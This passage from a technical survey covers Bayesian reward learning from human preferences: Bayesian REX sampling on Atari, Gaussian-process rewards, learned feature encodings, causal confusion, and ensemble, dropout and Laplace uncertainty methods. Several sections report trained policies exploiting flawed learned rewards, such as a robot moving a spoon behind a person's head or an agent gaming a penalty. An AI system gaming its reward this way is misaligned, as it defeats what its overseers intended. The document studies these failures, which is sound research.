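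| Gap between neighbours | Likelihood of the ranking | Relative likelihood if two neighbours swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | 1.0000 | 0.000000002 |

Once the gaps reach 10, widening them hardly raises the likelihood, but reversing a single pair reduces it to almost zero. The chain then moves freely among the weights that satisfy the ranking and almost never leaves that region. The posterior is close to uniform there, and the MAP reward scores only very slightly higher than the other samples.

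Predicted returns on Atari are often this far apart. Brown and colleagues evaluated four partly trained players in each game, from training runs like those that produced the demonstrations. The weakest and strongest players' average predicted returns differed by about 12 in Breakout, 32 in Seaquest, 41 in Beam Rider, 105 in Space Invaders and 202 in Enduro. Gaps between neighbouring demonstrations in a ranking of 12 are smaller, especially in Breakout, so the posterior still gives more probability to weights that separate them more widely. For pairs from opposite ends of the ranking, the preference is practically a hard constraint in every game.

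A hard constraint reduces one of the problems with treating 66 preferences as independent, because the 55 that follow from the other 11 hardly narrow the posterior further. However, it makes mistakes more serious. If the person accidentally swaps two neighbouring recordings whose true returns differ by 20, the true reward becomes 500 million times less likely than a similar one that matches the mistake. The Atari experiments did not test this, because their rankings came from the game scores and contained no errors. Lowering β to 0.05 would reduce the effect of such a mistake, because the correct preference would then have a probability of only 0.73 when the returns differ by 20.

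Even an error-free ranking leaves most of the weights undetermined. The likelihood and the prior depend on w only through its dot products with the 12 feature-count vectors. These vectors span at most 12 of the 64 dimensions, so changing w in the other 52 doesn't affect the score. If the ranking acts as a hard constraint, those 52 dimensions account for 81% of a sample's squared length on average. Their values average to zero in the exact posterior mean because positive and negative values are equally likely, but in each sampled reward they are random. A policy that behaves very differently from the demonstrations can therefore have very different returns under two samples that fit the ranking equally well.

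Later methods treat the person's reliability more explicitly. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model when people are assumed to make errors and a linear program when they are not. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) sets β separately for each query, based on the features the person is expected to pay attention to, and approximates the posterior with samples.

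### The 2019 version

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* introduced the same basic sampler with different features and settings:

| | 2019 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 65, from a network trained only on the ranking | 64, from the ranking and several prediction tasks |
| Constraint on the weights | Absolute values sum to 1 | Length is 1 |
| Prior | Uniform | Uniform where the worst return is non-negative |
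| Steps | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Proposal width | 0.005 | 0.005, or 0.05 for Seaquest |
| Products per proposal | Proportional to the number of preferences | One per demonstration |

The 2019 and 2020 versions have the same default proposal width, but the 2019 chain takes much larger steps relative to its weights. If the absolute values of 65 weights sum to 1, they average 0.015, so a change of 0.005 is a third of the average weight. In the 2020 version, 64 equal weights would each be 0.125, so the same change would be 4% of each weight.

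The earlier constraint also makes the proposals asymmetric. Vectors whose entries have absolute values summing to 1 can differ in Euclidean length, and the same random change turns a short vector further than a long one, so a move and its reverse are not equally likely. The acceptance rule doesn't correct for this, so the chain does not sample exactly from the stated posterior. Fixing the Euclidean length instead, as the 2020 work does, removes the problem.

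In the 2019 experiments, the posterior was also less useful for ranking policies in some games. Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted to the ranking, and proposed extra training tasks to improve them. The faster sampler could not fix this, because the frozen encoding limits which reward functions it can draw.

### Gaussian-process rewards

A linear reward can favour more or less of a feature, but not an intermediate amount. A Gaussian process can also represent a preference for an intermediate amount. It is a distribution over functions in which situations with similar features tend to have similar rewards, so the reward can rise and fall without anyone specifying its shape. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) credits Chu and Ghahramani with an earlier method that fit Gaussian processes to preferences but did not choose which queries to ask.

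Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, applied the idea to robots. Their reward is a function f of a trajectory's features, and the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ sets how noisy the person's answers are. With a difference of 1 and σ = 1, the probability is 0.76, close to the Bradley-Terry value of 0.73. The method fixes f at zero for one reference point because preferences determine f only up to an added constant.

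Combining this likelihood with a Gaussian process does not give another Gaussian process, so Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation. They find the most probable reward values for the compared trajectories, then fit a Gaussian there whose width is set by the curvature of the posterior at that peak. For N comparisons, the calculation uses a 2N × 2N matrix of similarities between trajectories. The 66 preferences from an Atari ranking would need a matrix of at most 132 × 132, which is easy to handle. The main limitation is the number of features, which Bıyık and colleagues assume is small, warning that the calculation becomes computationally heavy when it is large.

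Sampling from the Gaussian process is also more work than sampling a linear reward, because it has to be repeated for each trajectory considered, while one draw of linear weights gives the return of every trajectory. The Gaussian process's reward applies to a whole trajectory, but reinforcement learning on Atari needs a reward for each state.

In a user study, ten people taught a robot arm to play a form of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different score. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, so a linear reward could not make a target in the middle the best one. After 15 questions per method, the three methods performed as follows:

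| Reward and choice of questions | Preferences predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen for information | 74% | 6.9 |
| Linear, chosen for information | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, chosen at random | 62% | 5.1 |

The differences were statistically significant, although the accuracy figures come from only five test questions per person. The task also put the linear model at a particular disadvantage. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, and the Gaussian process eventually matched it. The Gaussian process is therefore a good choice when there are a few meaningful features, but with 64 learned features and a dozen recordings, it would have little basis for determining which differences matter.

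### Updating the posterior after each answer

Many robots ask questions one at a time and need a new posterior after every answer. Linear rewards remain a common choice for this. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) samples the reward weights with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which adjusts its proposals based on earlier samples instead of using a fixed σ. The weight vector can have any length up to 1, and a shorter vector makes preferences less predictable. The data can therefore influence the estimate of how reliable the person is, which Bayesian REX fixes in advance. A later version, *CRED* (2026), also assumes a linear reward and uses sampled weights to generate trajectories for new questions.

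*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, which updates the posterior after each answer with an extended Kalman filter instead of running a Markov chain. The method can change weights throughout the reward network, but only along 200 directions. By default, it finds these directions from the path the weights follow during a short initial training run. It then keeps a Gaussian posterior over the 200 coordinates, which the filter updates using a linear approximation of the preference likelihood around the current mean.

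Suppose a single weight has a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and the preferred trajectory has a feature count 2 higher than the other. At the prior mean, the predicted probability of the preference is 0.5 and rises by 0.5 per unit of weight. If the assumed noise variance is 0.25, the filter moves the mean to 0.5 and reduces the variance to 0.5. The exact posterior with β = 1 has a mean of 0.61 and a variance of 0.63, so the filter somewhat underestimates both in this case.

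Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 preference queries and clips of 50 steps. It was over 40 times faster than MCMC on the last layer. The filter needed only the newest answer for each update, while MCMC started again with all the answers and took more than a thousand steps each time. This advantage would matter less for a fixed ranking, where MCMC has to run only once. Averaged over the tasks, PreferenceEKF also predicted preferences at least as well as the alternatives.

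In a calibration test on one walking task with three random seeds, the method's predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies most closely among the five methods compared. This supports its predictions about preferences but does not establish that the spread it infers for the underlying rewards is correct. The labels in the main experiments came from simulated people who followed the Bradley-Terry model. When the labels came from many real people with differing preferences, none of the methods predicted them well, and a Gaussian can represent such disagreement with only one peak.

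PreferenceEKF still needs a feature encoding for image inputs. Zhou and Biyik found that raw pixels made the filter's update too demanding, so they used pretrained image embeddings.

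## Learning the feature encoding

Freezing the encoding makes sampling fast, but every reward that Bayesian REX can sample is then a weighted sum of the same 64 features. If no such sum comes close to the true reward, every reward in the posterior is wrong.

### What the encoding has to contain

The best weighted sum of the features has to match the true reward very closely, because errors add up along a trajectory. If it is off by up to 0.01 in each state, the predicted return over 2,000 states can be off by 20. The match also has to hold in the states that the final policy visits, which may look quite different from those in the demonstrations.

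The encoding must represent information in a form that a weighted sum can use. Suppose a robot feeds a person, and one feature gives the spoon's distance from the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind the head. A linear reward can favour lower or higher values of this feature, but it can't make zero the best value. The encoding would need another feature, such as the absolute distance.

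Sampling can't make up for a feature that is missing altogether. On the robot's floor, suppose the person's true reward is 10 for the dock and −10 for the carpet, and they compare the two recordings that start at C3. The last column shows the returns when the encoding has only the dock feature, with weight w:

| Recording | Dock count | Carpet count | True return | Return without the carpet feature |
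|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 1 | 1 | 0 | w |
| Western | 1 | 0 | 10 | w |

Without the carpet feature, the model assigns the preference for the western route a probability of 0.5 for every w. A thousand such preferences would multiply the likelihood of every w by the same number, so the posterior would still equal the prior. Running a longer chain would only draw more samples from the prior.

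With 64 features, a missing feature is harder to notice because the sampler can usually fit the ranking anyway. If the feature counts of the 12 recordings are linearly independent, the weights can be chosen to give the recordings any returns, and so to fit any ranking, even a random one. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the encoding contains the right features. Brown and colleagues leave detecting missing features to future work.

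### Five training tasks

The 2019 version, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, could train the encoding on either the ranking or auxiliary tasks. The 2020 version trains it on both at once. Four of its five tasks are self-supervised, meaning that the correct answers come from the recordings themselves, so they need no human labels.

| Task | Input | Prediction | What the encoding has to keep |
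|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | Encodings of two successive states | The action taken between them | The parts of the screen that the player controls |
| Forward dynamics | Encoding of a state, and the action | The next encoding, repeated for five steps | Short-term changes |
| Temporal distance | Encodings of two states from one recording | The number of steps between them | Long-term progress |
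| Variational autoencoder | One encoding | The original images | Everything visible |
| Ranking | Clips from two recordings | Which recording ranks higher | Whatever separates better play from worse |

Each task has a weakness that the others must compensate for. A network can solve inverse dynamics by tracking the player's ship and ignoring the enemies. Forward dynamics alone can be solved by an encoding that never changes, since its next value is easy to predict. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole image, but its loss is computed pixel by pixel, so a ball of 4 × 4 pixels, about 0.2% of an 84 × 84 frame, has little effect on it. Only the ranking task contains any information about what the person wants.

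For every task except the autoencoder, a single linear layer makes the prediction from the encoding. Brown and colleagues chose this so that weighted sums of the features would carry the useful information, since the linear reward is also a weighted sum of the features. In the temporal task, for example, the encoding does best if some weighted sum of the features rises steadily with time. The autoencoder reconstructs the images through six layers, so it can preserve information in a form that a linear reward can't use.

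The preference likelihood can be computed from video alone, but two of the pretraining tasks also need the recorded actions.

### The network and its training data

The network takes four successive greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, because a single frame doesn't show which way anything is moving. Four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, reduce these 28,224 values to 784. Two fully connected layers reduce them to 128 and then 64. Training minimises a weighted sum of the five losses. Brown and colleagues chose the weights by experiment to keep the losses balanced.

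The encoding is trained on the same 12 demonstrations that the sampler uses later. In four of the five games, the program draws 60,000 pairs of clips, each clip 50 to 100 steps long, with one from a worse demonstration and one from a better, and makes a single pass through them. For Enduro, a racing game, it uses full demonstrations because they had worked better there in the T-REX experiments. It draws 10,000 pairs, keeps only every third to sixth frame, and makes two passes.

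The 60,000 pairs contain little variety. If each recording has 2,000 states, each state appears in the clips almost 400 times on average. The method also uses the ranking twice, once to shape the features and once to weigh the reward functions built on them.

The recordings also don't include good play. The best Breakout demonstration scored 32 points, while the final policies scored about 390, so those policies reached many screens that were not in the encoder's training data. Brown and colleagues suggest adding exploratory trajectories to the pretraining data.

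Brown and colleagues also played recordings next to plots of the 64 features to see what the features respond to. In Enduro, some features rise when the player passes a car and others fall when a car passes the player, the two events the game scores. In Breakout, breaking a brick often causes a small spike, and many features drift as the game goes on, so they partly measure elapsed time. In Space Invaders, the autoencoder's reconstructions track the enemy ships but leave out the player's own, though Brown and colleagues think the encoding probably still contains it. These impressions from videos don't establish that a linear reward can use the features.

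### What self-supervision adds

To separate the effects of the tasks, Brown and colleagues trained one encoding on the ranking alone, one on the four self-supervised tasks and one on everything. They sampled a posterior for each and trained policies on its mean and MAP rewards. Their table for this experiment swaps the mean and MAP labels of the main results, so the scores below are for the better of the two policies:

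| Game | Best demonstration | Ranking only | Self-supervised only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

The ranking contributes most to the policies' performance. The policies beat the best demonstration in every game with the ranking alone, but fell below it in three games and scored zero in Enduro when the ranking was removed.

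Adding the self-supervised tasks raised the Beam Rider score by 37% and lowered the Space Invaders score by 25%. The differences in the other three games are small, and averaging over 30 games per policy doesn't measure how much retraining the encoding would change the result. Taking the better policy also overstates the combined encoding's performance in Enduro, where its other policy scored only 135, while both ranking-only policies scored above 470. Averaging the two policies' scores instead puts the combined encoding ahead only in Beam Rider.

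The evidence that self-supervision improves policies therefore comes mainly from one game. An earlier version of the method, trained without the full set of auxiliary tasks, had also learned a reward for Beam Rider that the player could exploit by moving back and forth between two enemy firing lanes, surviving without playing properly. The extra tasks may have helped remove that flaw. But their original purpose was to stop the features from overfitting to the ranking, and the ablation doesn't measure that overfitting.

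### Causal confusion

An irrelevant feature can distort the inferred reward as much as a missing one. Suppose the encoding has no carpet feature but has one for "is in column B". The western recording contains three squares in column B, and the northern one contains none. At β = 0.2, the person who dislikes the carpet prefers the western route 88% of the time. With the dock's weight fixed at 10, a weight of 3.33 on column B predicts the same rate, so with enough verdicts the posterior concentrates on that weight.

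This reward predicts the person's choices between the two routes perfectly, but a robot that optimises it will never dock, because staying at B1 forever is worth 33.3 and going on to the dock is worth 12.3.

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer but doesn't cause it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for causal confusion in reward learning. The paper also describes a related failure in the game CoinRun, where the coin was always to the right, so agents could learn to run right instead of learning to reach the coin.

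Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how often this happens when data are plentiful. They used three simulated tasks: moving a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task they took an expert policy, mixed in different amounts of random action and recorded 324 trajectories, which make 52,326 pairs. The true reward labelled every pair without error. A small neural network learned a reward from the labels, and reinforcement learning then optimised a policy for it. The table gives the network's accuracy on new pairs and the share of attempts in which each policy succeeded:

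| Task | Preferences predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In all three tasks, the poor policy scored higher on the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, for example 277 to 124 in feeding. So reinforcement learning hadn't failed. The robot had found behaviour that scored highly on the learned reward but that the training data didn't cover.

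In the feeding task, most recordings approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance to the mouth correlated with success. The network's reward kept increasing as this distance decreased, without limit, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly more common in the good recordings, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

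More data helped in feeding, where success rose from 0.057 with 780 preferences to 0.603 with 52,326, but success in the other two tasks stayed at 0.1 or below. A fourth task, a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on its speed, was an exception. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward no longer scored the worse policy much higher than the better one. Preference learning is less likely to fail when one visible feature largely determines the true reward.

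Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs. In the reaching task, removing features that don't affect the true reward, such as joint speed, greatly improved the policy, and the more of these distractors they left in, the worse the policy got. In the scratching task, adding data, enlarging the network, and removing the distractors were each not enough. Performance rose sharply only when they added a single feature for "has just scratched the itch", even though the network already had all the measurements needed to compute it.

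They also tested the effect of a missing feature by giving the reward network no information about what happened to the food. Success in feeding fell from 0.973 to 0.040, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth while spilling its contents. The first figure is well above the 0.603 in the main comparison, so the exact numbers depend on the set-up. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the robot needed this information to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

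These problems did not show up in held-out accuracy. When simulated people made occasional errors, a network with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than a network with 98.5% accuracy that was trained on less data. Two attempted remedies failed. Penalising the policy for leaving the training data made performance worse, because the robot learned to exploit the penalty as well. After 50 rounds of asking for new preferences about the latest policy's behaviour, the learned reward still had low test error but led to poor policies.

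These experiments used point estimates, and a posterior could catch some of the failures. If the robot's encoding has features for both the carpet and column B, the verdicts determine only that three times the column B weight minus the carpet weight equals 10. The posterior then includes the true reward, the false one and everything between them. The robot can detect its uncertainty about why the person prefers the western route, and a comparison of two routes that both avoid the carpet would resolve it. If the encoding lacks the carpet feature, the posterior concentrates on a wrong reward.

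An encoding should include too much rather than too little, but every extra feature is a possible distractor, and a dozen recordings are too few to rule out many of them. For example, the temporal task encourages the encoding to include a clock. Better players usually survive longer, and among the policies that Brown and colleagues evaluated in Beam Rider, game length correlated strongly with score. A reward for staying alive can therefore fit a ranking well.

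### Features taught by people

A person who knows which feature matters can teach it directly. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) introduced feature traces for this purpose. To teach a robot arm to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop, where the feature is at its highest, and moves it away until the distance is comfortable. The method assumes that the feature falls steadily along the trace and, unless the person specifies otherwise, that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest.

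One trace gives many comparisons, because every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. A trace of 31 states, the average length in one experiment, contains 465 ordered pairs. A small network learns the feature from these pairs by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the values of single states. A second loss term makes all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one.

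Four traces from an expert were enough to learn the height above the table or the distance from the laptop. A feature for passing between two objects needed more traces and remained less accurate. In a user study, 12 people taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were far closer to the true ones than untrained networks, and did not differ significantly from expert-taught features (p = 0.096). However, all 12 had a technical background, and a sample that small could easily miss a real difference.

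The robot can also detect that it lacks a feature. In Bobu and colleagues' method, the robot estimates β from how efficiently a person's push on its arm changes the features it already has. If a much smaller push would have changed them by the same amount, β is low and the person was probably correcting something else, so the robot asks for traces of a new feature. This addresses the problem Bayesian REX leaves open, although a careless push can also produce a low β.

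Once the robot has the features, it needs little further input to learn their weights. In tests with one feature missing, the resulting rewards generalised better than those of a neural network trained on demonstrations alone. When novices taught all the features in simulation, the advantage was less clear.

The method takes 27 numbers as input, including the positions of the robot's joints and of known objects, so it would need a vision system to work from camera images. Even with so few inputs, correlations between positions and orientations caused so much trouble that Bobu and colleagues trained on one or the other. Teaching features separately reduces causal confusion in the reward, but it can still occur in the features themselves.

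### Encodings from pretrained vision models

An encoder trained on a dozen recordings is unlikely to learn to recognize objects, so recent work on robots starts from large pretrained image models. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) froze DINOv3, an image model with 21 million parameters, and a text encoder for the goal. They then trained a small network on top of both with a ranking loss, using 770 trajectories from simulated tasks such as opening doors and pulling handles.

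The learned reward orders pairs of states correctly more than 80% of the time when their true rewards differ by 6% to 70% of the reward range. Accuracy drops for larger differences because states with very different rewards can look almost alike, such as just before and after an object slips out of the gripper. An encoding from a general image model may not capture the detail that determines the reward.

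*HALO* (2025) uses the same approach for robot navigation. It freezes the older DINOv2 and trains further layers on people's yes-or-no preferences. To specify in advance which part of the scene matters, it weights each part of the image by whether the robot's intended path crosses it.

Without such training, general models make poor reward functions. *DenseReward* (2026) reports a mean error of 0.081 in predicting a robot's reward. General vision-language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had errors of 0.289 and 0.293, so doubling the size did not help. In *VLP* (2025), a model trained on preferences beat six rewards built from pretrained vision or vision-language models, including CLIP, which matches images to captions. These pretrained models contain much of the relevant information, but their training never required them to rank attempts at a task.

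*What Matters to You?* (2023) uses preferences to adjust the encoder itself instead of adding a reward network on top. The reward then measures how closely the robot's behaviour matches an expert's in the adjusted features. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) reports that this approach needed half as much human data as standard preference learning in simulation, and a fifth as much on a real robot arm. Like the Atari ablation, both results suggest that the information in people's answers is mostly about which features matter.

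### Which encodings come with a posterior

Few of these encodings have a posterior over rewards on top of them:

| Method | Source of the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 12 ranked recordings | Sampled posterior over 64 weights |
| PreferenceEKF, on images | Pretrained image embeddings | Gaussian posterior along 200 directions |
| Feature traces | People | Point estimate of the weights |
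| *Rewarding DINO* | Frozen DINOv3 and a ranking loss | One score per state |
| *HALO* | Frozen DINOv2 and preferences | One score per state and action |
| *What Matters to You?* | Pretrained encoder adjusted with preferences | One reward |

Bobu and colleagues cite a 2013 Bayesian method by Choi and Kim that infers features and rewards jointly, and their own earlier work, which keeps a probability distribution over both the weights and β. Neither starts from a modern image encoder.

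Computation is not the obstacle, because the last hidden layer in *Rewarding DINO* has only eight units, and the Bayesian REX sampler could explore their weights more easily than the 64 it handles on Atari. Human-taught features are fewer still, and a person can check what each one means, so a posterior over their weights would be easier to interpret than one over the weights of 64 unnamed features. In either case, the posterior would cover only the weights and treat the features as certain.

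## Ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations for large networks

Bayesian REX samples 64 weights and holds the rest of the network fixed. Ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations can capture uncertainty in more of the network or need less computation than sampling. An ensemble trains several networks, dropout switches units off at random during prediction, and a Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around one trained solution.

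### Training several networks

An ensemble is a set of K networks that learn from the same preferences but start from different random weights, and often see different random parts of the data. If network k predicts the return R_k for a trajectory, then

mean = (1/K) Σ R_k and spread = √(Σ (R_k − mean)² / (K − 1))

The spread of the networks' predictions measures uncertainty only if those predictions differ where data are missing. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for a linear model with Gaussian noise, an ensemble member is an exact draw from the posterior if it fits a noisy copy of the data while staying close to its own random draw from the prior.

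Suppose a person could rate squares directly and gave the carpet −10. If the noise variance is 25 and the prior has mean 0 and variance 100, the exact posterior has mean −8 and variance 20. For one ensemble member, adding random noise to the rating might give −13, and the draw from the prior might be 5. Its estimate would then be 0.8 × (−13) + 0.2 × 5 = −9.4. Over many members, the estimates also have mean −8 and variance 20. On a square that nobody rated, each member keeps its own prior draw, so the variance stays at 100. If training instead pulled every member towards 0, they would all predict 0 there and the ensemble would look certain.

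Osband and colleagues give each ensemble member a second neural network with fixed random weights, which acts as a prior, and train the first network so that the sum of the two fits the data. In their reinforcement learning tests, this worked significantly better than ensembles without the prior, though the networks learned Q-values rather than rewards.

### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout sets each unit of a network to zero with probability p during training. If it stays on afterwards, each random mask gives a different prediction, so only one network needs to be trained. The same two formulas give the mean and spread of the predictions over K masks.

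Suppose the features contribute c₁, c₂ and so on to the carpet's reward, p is 0.5, and the program doubles the surviving contributions to compensate. The spread is then √(c₁² + c₂² + …), which has no term for the amount of evidence. If one feature contributes the whole −10, the spread is 10. If 100 features contribute −0.1 each, the reward is still −10 but the spread is 1.

Osband and colleagues make this a general objection by proving that duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, whereas a posterior would narrow. AVRIL's fitted variance has the same flaw. Osband et al. call their lemma "somewhat contrived", and later versions of dropout adjust the dropout rate to the data, but if the rate is fixed, the spread need not shrink as data is added. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) adds that dropout only perturbs a single fitted network locally, while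 an ensemble can contain networks that fit the data differently.

### A Gaussian around one solution

The Laplace approximation, which Bıyık and colleagues applied to a Gaussian process, also works for network weights. Ordinary training finds the most probable weights, and the Gaussian centred on them has the inverse of the curvature matrix H as its covariance. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language-model rewards, gives this matrix for a linear reward:

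H = Σ p(1 − p) × (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the preferences, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected items, p is the predicted probability of the preference, and λ is the inverse of the prior variance. The reward of an item with features z has standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z). More preferences increase H, so this standard deviation does shrink with evidence.

In the earlier example, a single weight has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the preferred trajectory has a feature count 2 higher. The Laplace approximation gives a mean of 0.52 and a variance of 0.56, fairly close to the exact 0.61 and 0.63. The approximation is much worse if the counts differ by 100, as they can when a program sums features over thousands of Atari states. The exact posterior is then almost the positive half of the prior's bell curve, with mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.60. The Laplace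 Gaussian has mean 0.07 and standard deviation 0.35, so it gives 42% probability to negative weights, although the preference makes them very unlikely.

The three methods need different amounts of computation:

| Method | Training | Storage | One prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of K networks | K runs | K networks | K passes |
| Dropout on the last layer, K masks | One run | One network | One pass and K weighted sums |
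| Laplace on d weights | One run, then one pass over the data for H | One network and a d × d matrix | One pass and about d² multiplications |

For all of the Atari image network's roughly 150,000 weights, H would have 22.5 billion entries and take up 90 GB, so the approximation is usually limited to the last layer or a small set of added weights.

### Scores on Atari

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble and with dropout, but not with a Laplace approximation. The ensemble had five T-REX networks, each trained from its own random initialization on its own clips of the 12 recordings. For dropout, they trained one network on full recordings with a dropout probability of 0.5 on the last layer, then sampled 50 dropout masks after training. They applied each mask to every state of both recordings in a pair, so that it represented one reward function.

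The table gives the average game score over 30 games after reinforcement learning on each reward:

| Game | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, MAP reward | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,505 | 5,870 | 5,925 | 7,243 |
| Breakout | 391 | 393 | 254 | 53 |
| Enduro | 488 | 135 | 282 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 735 | 606 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,119 | 961 | 1,165 | 388 |

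Dropout won clearly in Beam Rider and came last in the other games, tied with the ensemble in Seaquest. The ensemble's small leads over Bayesian REX in Beam Rider and Space Invaders are within the variation between episodes. The ensemble's score of zero in Seaquest is odd, because a single T-REX network had scored 747 there. One bad network or one failed training run could be responsible. The 30 episodes can't rule this out because they all come from the same trained policy.

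### Judging a policy that does nothing

Brown and colleagues also used each method to predict the returns of the four partly trained players, A to D in order of strength, and of a policy that never acts. Doing nothing scores no points, but in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest it can keep the game running for 99,994 steps. A reward that pays a little for each step would therefore favour it. The table compares it with D, the strongest of the four:

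| Game | Ensemble mean: D | Ensemble mean: nothing | Dropout mean: D | Dropout mean: nothing | Dropout 0.05-VaR: D | Dropout 0.05-VaR: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 282 | −1,000 | 64 | 171 | 11 | −3,386 |
| Breakout | −58 | −39,338 | 56 | 6,051 | 29 | 3,912 |
| Enduro | 1,081 | −1,618 | 663 | 1,084 | 422 | 850 |
| Seaquest | −386 | −19,818 | 280 | 16,211 | 214 | 10,479 |
| Space Invaders | 443 | −212 | 29 | 8 | 16 | −9 |

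The ensemble's mean ranked doing nothing last in all five games. But it ranked A, the weakest player, above B, C and D in Breakout and Seaquest, and it put C and D in the wrong order by a small margin in Space Invaders.

In Breakout, the ensemble seems to have penalised long games. This probably explains why it correctly marked down the do-nothing policy and wrongly marked down a policy that scores 389 points over 13,762 steps. Compared with A, predicted return falls by 0.39 per extra step for the do-nothing policy and by 0.40 for the high-scoring one.

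Dropout had the opposite pattern. It ordered A to D correctly in every game by both the mean and the 0.05-VaR, but in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest it ranked doing nothing above all four by both measures. In Beam Rider, it made this mistake by the mean but not by the 0.05-VaR. This is probably because a mask can remove a feature's contribution but can't reverse its sign. If nearly every feature adds a little reward per step, all 50 masks give more reward for surviving longer, because each keeps part of the same fitted reward.

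Bayesian REX's mean also placed doing nothing above all four players in three of the games, so on this test the ensemble did best.

The 0.05-VaR figures are not directly comparable across the methods. Bayesian REX averages a policy's feature counts over 100 games before applying the sampled rewards, so its 0.05-VaR reflects only uncertainty about the reward. The other two methods score each of the 100 games separately, so their figures also include variation between games. An ensemble of five networks is also too small to estimate a 5% tail. Its predictions for 100 games give 500 returns, and the 0.05-VaR is about the 25th lowest. If one network consistently predicts the lowest returns, that value depends on it alone.

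The ensemble's 0.05-VaR in Beam Rider was −120 for A and −304 for D, although D plays far better. Brown and colleagues conclude that such bounds are uninformative, but part of the problem is their normalisation, which subtracted each network's average prediction for A from all its other predictions. All five networks then necessarily agree on A's average, so a policy can look riskier just because it differs more from A.

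### How far the comparison favours sampling

Brown and colleagues conclude that Bayesian REX is better than or competitive with both alternatives in every game except Beam Rider. That is a fair summary of the trained policies' scores. Only Bayesian REX used the self-supervised training tasks, but these don't explain its lead in Breakout and Seaquest, because it kept that lead when its features were learned from the ranking alone.

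The claim that a sampled posterior gives better uncertainty estimates has less support. The ensemble was better at rejecting the do-nothing policy, and dropout was better at ordering the ordinary players, because Bayesian REX narrowly swapped C and D in Seaquest. The methods also learned their features differently and used different clips. A cleaner test would freeze one encoding, apply an ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation and MCMC to its last layer, and repeat each several times. MCMC would then serve as the reference, and any difference from it would come from the approximation.

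### Reward models for language models

A reward model for a language model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one score. It learns from pairs of responses through the Bradley-Terry formula, so the inference problem is the same, with texts in place of trajectories. But the networks in the following experiments have between 70 million and 32 billion weights.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) hoped an ensemble would reduce the number of human comparisons needed. They estimated that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. They made several copies of one pretrained language model, gave each a new random last layer, and fine-tuned the whole network on comparisons of summaries. For each copy, they gave double weight to a random half of the comparisons and left out the rest.

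The predicted preferences were well calibrated. Among pairs where the model was 80% confident, it was right about 80% of the time. However, choosing the comparisons on which the copies disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random. To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on all the data, so they knew the true probability of every preference. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36. They suspect that the copies were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. In the carpet example, this would be like giving every copy nearly the same draw from the prior.

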